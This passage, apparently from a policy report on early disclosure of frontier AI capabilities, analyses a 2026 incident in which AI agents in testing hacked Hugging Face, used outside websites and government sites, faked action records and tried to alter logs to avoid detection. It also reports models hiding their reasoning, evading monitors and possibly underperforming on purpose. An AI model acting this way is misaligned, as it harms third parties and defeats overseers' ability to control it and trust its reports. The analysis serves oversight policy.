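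Congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company's reply of 31 August named no agency it had informed. OpenAI may still have informed one, but none of these accounts describes the company warning a government before it told the public.

Casar also wrote that the breach was far larger than OpenAI had first disclosed. Roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary. METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but Casar says they had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the events of May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

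Other developers had similar accidents. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during tests before release, Sabin reported. British government researchers also disclosed that models had cheated in hacking tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026).

### A German wiki and US government websites

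On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public, and it promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

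Fortune (2026) reported that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities tied to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers took this as evidence that OpenAI staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much the staff understood.

Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) soon reported that agents had used more than 10 further websites for unauthorised communication. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) called the agents' campaign "more sprawling and significant" than OpenAI had previously disclosed.

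On 25 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had also used several US government websites in unexpected ways. They had read public information on two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as well as Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no sign that they had entered SEC accounts, seen private information or changed anything, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026).

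*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and several state governments, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

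The table compares the dates for the three cases.

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | US government websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Main intrusion 11–13 July | Still under way in June | No date given |
| Detection | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI 19–20 July | No confirmed date | During OpenAI's review, no date given |
| Developer's notice to the victim | By 21 July | No date given | No date given |
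| Notice to government | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; White House adviser briefed by 23 July | No date given | No date given for any agency |
| Publication | Hugging Face 16 July; OpenAI 21 July; full report 26 August | Outside researchers 4 September; OpenAI 5 September | 25 September |

Without dates for the government websites, it is impossible to judge whether OpenAI was prompt. The company says it notifies organisations when it identifies a possible effect on their systems, and that a notice doesn't necessarily mean there was a security incident. Sam Altman said the wider review covered agents' use of the internet "during training and evaluation", so at least some of this activity probably came from models that customers could not yet use.

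### Why state reporting laws arguably did not apply

In July 2026, California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that none of the three would clearly have required OpenAI to report the breach. They note that the laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident." Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, at least a bodily injury, and the breach injured nobody.

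The fourth category has three conditions, and an incident must meet them all:

- **Deception.** The model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July it was unclear whether the agents had hidden anything or had simply used every available means to solve the task.
- **Setting.** The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The breach arguably met this condition, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and did not expect an attack on a real company.
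- **Catastrophic risk.** The incident must demonstrate a material increase in the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest to establish, because a breach with limited financial damage is a long way from mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

Later evidence makes the first condition easier to meet. According to Casar, investigators found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs to avoid detection. The third condition remains doubtful.

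A developer often can't know whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk of catastrophe until someone has investigated it, so Arnold and Llerena think the laws require developers to reach a conclusion before they report. They would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals an advanced ability in a field such as biology or hacking, or exposes a security failure. A developer busy containing an incident could send a short notice first and the details later.

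They also want the laws to cover unreleased models, which would help close the gaps that Kwon and Casper found around internal use. Many such reports could be periodic, with urgent notice only for the most severe incidents.

Even if SB 53 had applied, it would not have made the breach public any sooner. OpenAI told the public in one day, and the law allows 15. If that period began when OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, it could have waited until early August. A legal duty would have mattered more for the wiki, if the definition had been wide enough to include it.

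### Models that employees are afraid to release

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that by November many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could safely go to the public, and that in internal tests the models had become "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control". Some thought better methods could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

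The sources also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. That would matter for early reporting, because a developer can't report what its tests miss. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

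Mills's sources may not be typical of the two companies' staff, since worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. But in the replies Mills reports, neither company disputes that the models are hard to control, and the summer's incidents make the claim easier to believe. If the employees are right, the public is safer without these models, but the companies' own staff may keep using them.

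### Rules that reward keeping models in-house

Both companies are discussing whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. The public would then get products built with the models, for example in science or mathematics. Rules that apply only at release would not cover the models themselves.

Companies already have other reasons to hold models back. Stix and colleagues argue that automating AI research could eventually be worth more than selling access to a model, and that withholding a model keeps competitors from using or studying it. They point to Safe Superintelligence, which says its first product will be a superintelligent system, so any earlier models would probably stay in-house.

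Stricter release rules add to these incentives, but the size of the effect depends on the rule. Writing a transparency report costs very little compared with the revenue from a successful model, so few companies would give up a launch to avoid one. A rule that could block a launch or delay it for months would have a stronger effect. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release, and nothing suggests that OpenAI kept it internal to avoid reporting requirements.

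Applying the same duties to internal use would remove the advantage of staying in-house, but Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only the risk assessments it carries out, it may skip them or do them less thoroughly. They would therefore set minimum requirements for the assessments themselves.

### The damage so far

The breach at Hugging Face did the most documented harm. Sabin reported that agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reproduced Hugging Face's first statement, which described access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The company had to replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and advise its users to change their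 access tokens.

During the same incident, agents got into four accounts on other services. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, but OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data or its products. These reports include no estimate of the financial damage and no injuries. On the government websites, the agents mostly read public information.

Someone could make a good case from this record that the serious risk starts at release. A few hundred employees and testers are easier to supervise than millions of customers, and a developer can switch off a model that exists only on its own computers, as OpenAI did when it deactivated and encrypted the research model. Hugging Face stopped the attack without any warning from OpenAI. The agents were looking for test answers, and better isolation might have kept them from reaching anyone. Reuters noted that the activity on the additional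 websites "did not amount to hacking".

These are good reasons to think that misuse by strangers, which could affect far more people, mostly begins at release, but they are less reassuring about accidents. The damage at Hugging Face was limited partly because the agents were after a narrow set of data, and agents with the same skills could do much more harm in a hospital's systems. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot". Theft could also give strangers access to an internal model, and a developer can't switch off a stolen copy.

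### Would earlier reports have prevented it?

Earlier capability reports would probably have prevented very little of this damage. OpenAI published GPT-5.6's full system card on 9 July, two days before agents entered Hugging Face's servers. The UK institute's tests had also shown that models such as Sol could sustain long, complicated attacks. Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks already gave good reason to expect frontier models could carry out such an attack.

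A report on the research model would have shown that OpenAI had another model in-house that was very good at hacking. It would not have told Hugging Face which flaws to fix, because the agents used some that nobody had known about. A government official might have asked how OpenAI was isolating the model, and a good answer could have prevented the breach. But the official would have had to think to ask, and OpenAI would have had to know the answer.

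Information about the early warnings would have been more useful. The first unauthorised internet access came 46 days before the intrusion, and the alert that staff dismissed came 14 days before it. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. It could have stopped the tests without telling anyone outside the company, so the main failure was internal. A duty to report such events might still have helped by forcing someone to combine what different teams knew.

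Stix and colleagues recommend that developers give selected staff and government agencies a system card before internal use begins, describing the model's abilities, test results and safety measures. This would cover much of the information outsiders lacked in the summer of 2026, but it would only be as good as the developer's own understanding. Even on 21 July, after the agents had escaped, OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated", so a card written in May would probably have said the same.

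## Whether earlier findings would be reliable and useful

A developer can report only what its tests have found, and tests on an unfinished model can overstate or understate its capabilities. Even a correct warning is of little use if the people who receive it can't act on it. There is now evidence on whether recipients can act, because Anthropic gave outsiders a dangerous model early in 2026 and has since published figures on what they did with it.

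### What an early test can miss

Tests of a checkpoint usually understate the finished model's capabilities because later training adds ability. For example, the UK institute found that a May checkpoint of Mythos Preview was more capable than the April version.

A model will also do better when it can run code and search the internet than when it answers from memory, and people often find better ways to prompt and use a model in the months after its release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers allow a margin for these improvements, or treat a test result as valid only for a limited time. It also points out that developers usually test one model at a time, but an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for the practical details.

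A model also does better, sometimes much better, with more computing power per question. Suppose a checkpoint breaks into a practice system in 10% of its attempts. If it gets 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. An attacker needs only one success and can usually tell when a break-in has worked. A developer that allowed only one attempt per task to save money would therefore greatly understate how dangerous the model would be in the hands of a well-funded attacker.

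For Mythos Preview's biology tests, Anthropic relied on automated scores to link a thoroughly tested checkpoint to later versions. In April 2025 the Forum called such techniques "not yet reliable", so developers make cautious assumptions about how much a model might still change.

A model might also hide an ability. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes a low score harder to trust, though it doesn't show that the model hid an ability. The Forum advises developers to investigate surprisingly low scores as well as high ones, since a low score could come from a faulty test or a model deliberately underperforming. Early checkpoints may have a small advantage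 here because they are probably worse at recognising a test.

### What a test can exaggerate

Many hacking tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. The Forum notes that these test only part of what a real attack involves. A real target may have better defences and staff who notice an intruder. Astra, for example, solved far more of Irregular's challenges than its predecessor but never broke into a fully hardened target.

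Biology trials can also exaggerate the danger, because the organisers give novices a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to arrange. But a reassuring result isn't conclusive either, because a trial with few participants can miss a real effect.

These errors matter less when an early test finds a dangerous capability than when it finds none. If a checkpoint can already do something dangerous, the finished model probably can too, unless the developer adds safeguards that prevent it, but a checkpoint's failure is much weaker evidence that the finished model will also fail. A government could therefore take an early warning fairly seriously without treating the absence of one as evidence that the model is safe.

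### Early signs and forecasts

Developers use leading indicators to decide which models need the slow, expensive tests. These are cheap measurements that may show a jump in ability during training. One is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A developer can track it on biology papers, for example, before the model can answer questions about them. Some developers also give partial credit on difficult tasks to see a model getting closer to a skill before it succeeds. According to the Forum, a few have begun building dashboards to follow such measurements in real time.

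The Forum says that if further tests confirm a worrying jump, a developer may tighten security for the rest of training or add safeguards before staff use the model. An indicator good enough for those decisions could also be good enough for a short private notice to a government. It would be a poor basis for a public statement about what the model can do, because nobody can yet infer real-world danger from a drop in perplexity.

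The Forum's advice on when to test depends on the type of danger. Misuse by people with few resources generally requires a wide release, so developers can deal with it closer to launch. A model that acts on its own, deceives its testers or would be especially useful to a sophisticated thief can be dangerous before release. The advice implies that release is too late a deadline for some findings, which is notable coming from a body that the industry supports.

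Forecasts can give even more notice than leading indicators, but recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records on other subjects, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders expected slightly too much.

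The errors also vary by field. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. The forecast for a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecast for Cybench, a hacking benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low, so a government that had planned its cyber defences around it would have started late.

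If forecasts keep erring in this direction, a government that relies on them is more likely to prepare too late than too soon. Todd's results also suggest asking the developers, whose leaders made the most accurate forecasts. But developers have a commercial interest in promising rapid progress, and predicting a benchmark score is easier than predicting when a model will become dangerous.

### Who got Mythos Preview early

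In February, Anthropic (2026) began using an early snapshot of Mythos Preview to look for flaws in open-source software. It announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic said at the time that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

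These partners therefore had roughly two to three months with the model before Claude Fable 5, the first public model of its class, came out in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access, so these new partners had less than a month with the model before Fable 5 came out, and possibly only days. Fable 5's guardrails made this short lead time less serious.

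By 22 May, the first group of about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

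The February start also shows how an early model can produce reliable findings. A software flaw is real or not regardless of which model found it, so Anthropic didn't have to predict what the finished Mythos Preview would be able to do. By 22 May, security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 possible flaws in open-source software that the model had rated serious. About 91% were real, though only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

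### What remained unpatched

Anthropic has published running totals for the open-source part of the work. The November figures in the table, from Anthropic (2026), include flaws found by other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected by those reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
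| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. By May, some maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Most of the possible flaws hadn't reached a maintainer, because people have to check them first and too few are available to do it.

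The gap between the 5,087 reports and the 629 patches released makes the danger look somewhat worse than it is. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some of the reports were recent. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of them will be wrong. On the other hand, a released patch only helps people who install it.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. It also looked at 34 published reports about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, from a newer Anthropic scanning service. Curl's maintainers had decided that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws, and not yet judged the other nine.

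VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and suggests that the danger was exaggerated. But the count would be just as low if the project had worked as intended and maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers found them.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism but points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, the flaw never appears in Anthropic's totals. The public figures may therefore cover the slowest part of the project. In three weeks, companies used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes often depend on volunteers.

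### The clearinghouse and CAISI

Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June, was meant to help with this backlog. It launched on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. It takes in reports of flaws found with AI, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them on through VINCE, an existing reporting system at Carnegie Mellon University. Companies don't have to take part, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs rather than directing companies to make them.

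Experts were doubtful a month later, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on how people report software flaws, said the group that handles VINCE reports could not afford enough analysts. Without more analysts, a report could wait weeks or months for someone to read it, which could use up all the time gained by finding the flaw early.

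The experts disagreed about how much a central check would add. Moussouris thought that validating reports and removing duplicates could be valuable if the government did it well. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought the worry about false reports was a bit outdated, because organisations using models like Mythos had become much better at telling real flaws from false ones. The curl reports suggest checking still matters, at least when developers send findings to maintainers unreviewed. Lorenc saw a clearer role for the government in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

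CAISI, which deals with models rather than flaws, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since its first agreements in August 2024. This shows that a government body can receive models before release and test them regularly. It is weaker evidence that early testing makes anyone safer, because NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements" in general terms and gives no example of a danger that CAISI's testers caught or a launch that changed as a result.

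### If a fix takes 60 days

To illustrate how much difference the length of notice could make, suppose a fix takes 60 days to reach most users after the maintainer learns of the flaw. Anthropic found that a serious Mythos Preview bug took two weeks to patch on average, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully. These figures add up to 57 days, close to the assumed 60, although they come from different sets of flaws.

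Suppose also that attackers can't use the new model until its release, and that the notice identifies the flaws. Users are then exposed for 60 days if the notice comes at release, and for 30 days if it comes 30 days earlier. With 120 days' notice, the fix is in place 60 days before release, so users aren't exposed.

But earlier notices will be wrong more often. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that for every ten dangerous models, developers raise two false alarms if they give notice 30 days before release, four at 60 days and eight at 120 days. Each false alarm wastes work, and engineers may put off other repairs to deal with it. The table measures this harm in days of exposure. One false alarm does as much harm as leaving users exposed for 10 days in the low-harm case and 100 days in the high-harm case.

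| Notice | Exposure per dangerous model | Exposure for ten models | False alarms | Total, cheap false alarms | Total, expensive false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 60 days | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 30 days before | 30 days | 300 | 2 | 320 | 500 |
| 60 days before | None | 0 | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| 120 days before | None | 0 | 8 | 80 | 800 |

Sixty days' notice is best whether false alarms do little harm or a lot, because the fix takes 60 days and earlier notice only adds false alarms. Giving 120 days' notice is far better than giving 30 if false alarms do little harm, but worse than giving none if they do a lot. The 30 days in the June executive order would help in both cases but would leave half the exposure.

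The result depends on what the notice contains. A test score shows that a model is good at finding flaws but doesn't identify them, so the 60 days don't start until someone finds the flaws. If defenders needed 30 days with the model to do that, the work would take 90 days in total. Users would then be exposed for 60 days if defenders got 30 days' notice, but 120 days' notice would still be enough. This is a good argument for giving some defenders the model itself, as Anthropic did. The software industry already allows more than 30 days. By convention, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out.

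The calculation also understates the risk before release. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks, so attackers with an older model might exploit a flaw while users are still installing the fix. Some users never install it. In Verizon's data, organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a federal list of flaws known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier.

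A rival's model could also end the notice period early. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI had Astra by August. Johnson (2026) reported in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that cheaper models were also improving quickly at hacking in August. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour defenders. No single developer controls how long this window lasts.

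### When more time doesn't help

Extra time helps a recipient only as far as its staff can use it. At about three known patches a day, another 30 days would bring about 100 more open-source patches and another 120 days about 390, but 4,458 reported flaws have no known patch. For these projects, paying more people to write and check fixes would probably do more good than an earlier warning. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at the project's launch, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

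Górny (2026), who packages open-source software for the Gentoo operating system, writes in *The next circle of security hell* that maintainers have many reports left even after discarding the junk, and must work out how serious each one is and whether a proposed fix would break something else. Volunteers who hurry may make the software worse. More notice would help them if it spread the same reports over a longer period, but not if it brought more reports.

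Other recipients lack the legal power to force companies to act on findings. Gold Eagle's staff could learn of a dangerous flaw months ahead and still be unable to make a company fix it, just as officials who test a model under the June order can't stop its launch.

Early notice can do harm if the recipient can't keep it secret. Moussouris called a central store of unpatched flaws a "juicy target", since an attacker who broke into VINCE wouldn't have to break into more than a thousand projects and companies separately. Longer notice means the flaws stay in that store for longer. Companies also worry about what happens to the information they share. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, warned in early September that the 2015 law protecting companies that share cyber threat information was due to expire at the end of the month. It advised companies to check whether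 contracts could protect them if the law expired.

### Biology is slower

A software company can write a fix once and send it to millions of computers almost for free, but a vaccine has to go through trials, and then factories have to make it and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. The first COVID-19 vaccine was developed exceptionally fast, yet it still took almost 11 months from when scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 to when British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December.

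If a countermeasure took 330 days instead of 60, thirty days' notice would reduce the exposure by only 9%, and 120 days' notice by 36%. Even these reductions assume that scientists would know from the warning what to work on. A finding that a model can help novices make biological weapons doesn't identify the pathogen an attacker would choose, so a government that started developing a vaccine could easily pick the wrong one. False alarms would also be expensive, because factories might make millions of doses that nobody needed.

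Months of notice are more useful for measures that work against many pathogens, because nobody has to guess the pathogen. A developer can finish the filters that stop its model from answering dangerous questions, and officials can test them. Companies that make DNA to order can improve their checks on customers and the sequences they request. Much of this work would still be useful if the alarm were false.

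A government would need to start work on vaccines and treatments a year or more before a dangerous model was released, probably before the developer had a checkpoint to test. It would therefore have to rely on forecasts. To waste less money if a forecast was wrong, it could pay for things that any outbreak would require, such as spare manufacturing capacity and better disease surveillance.
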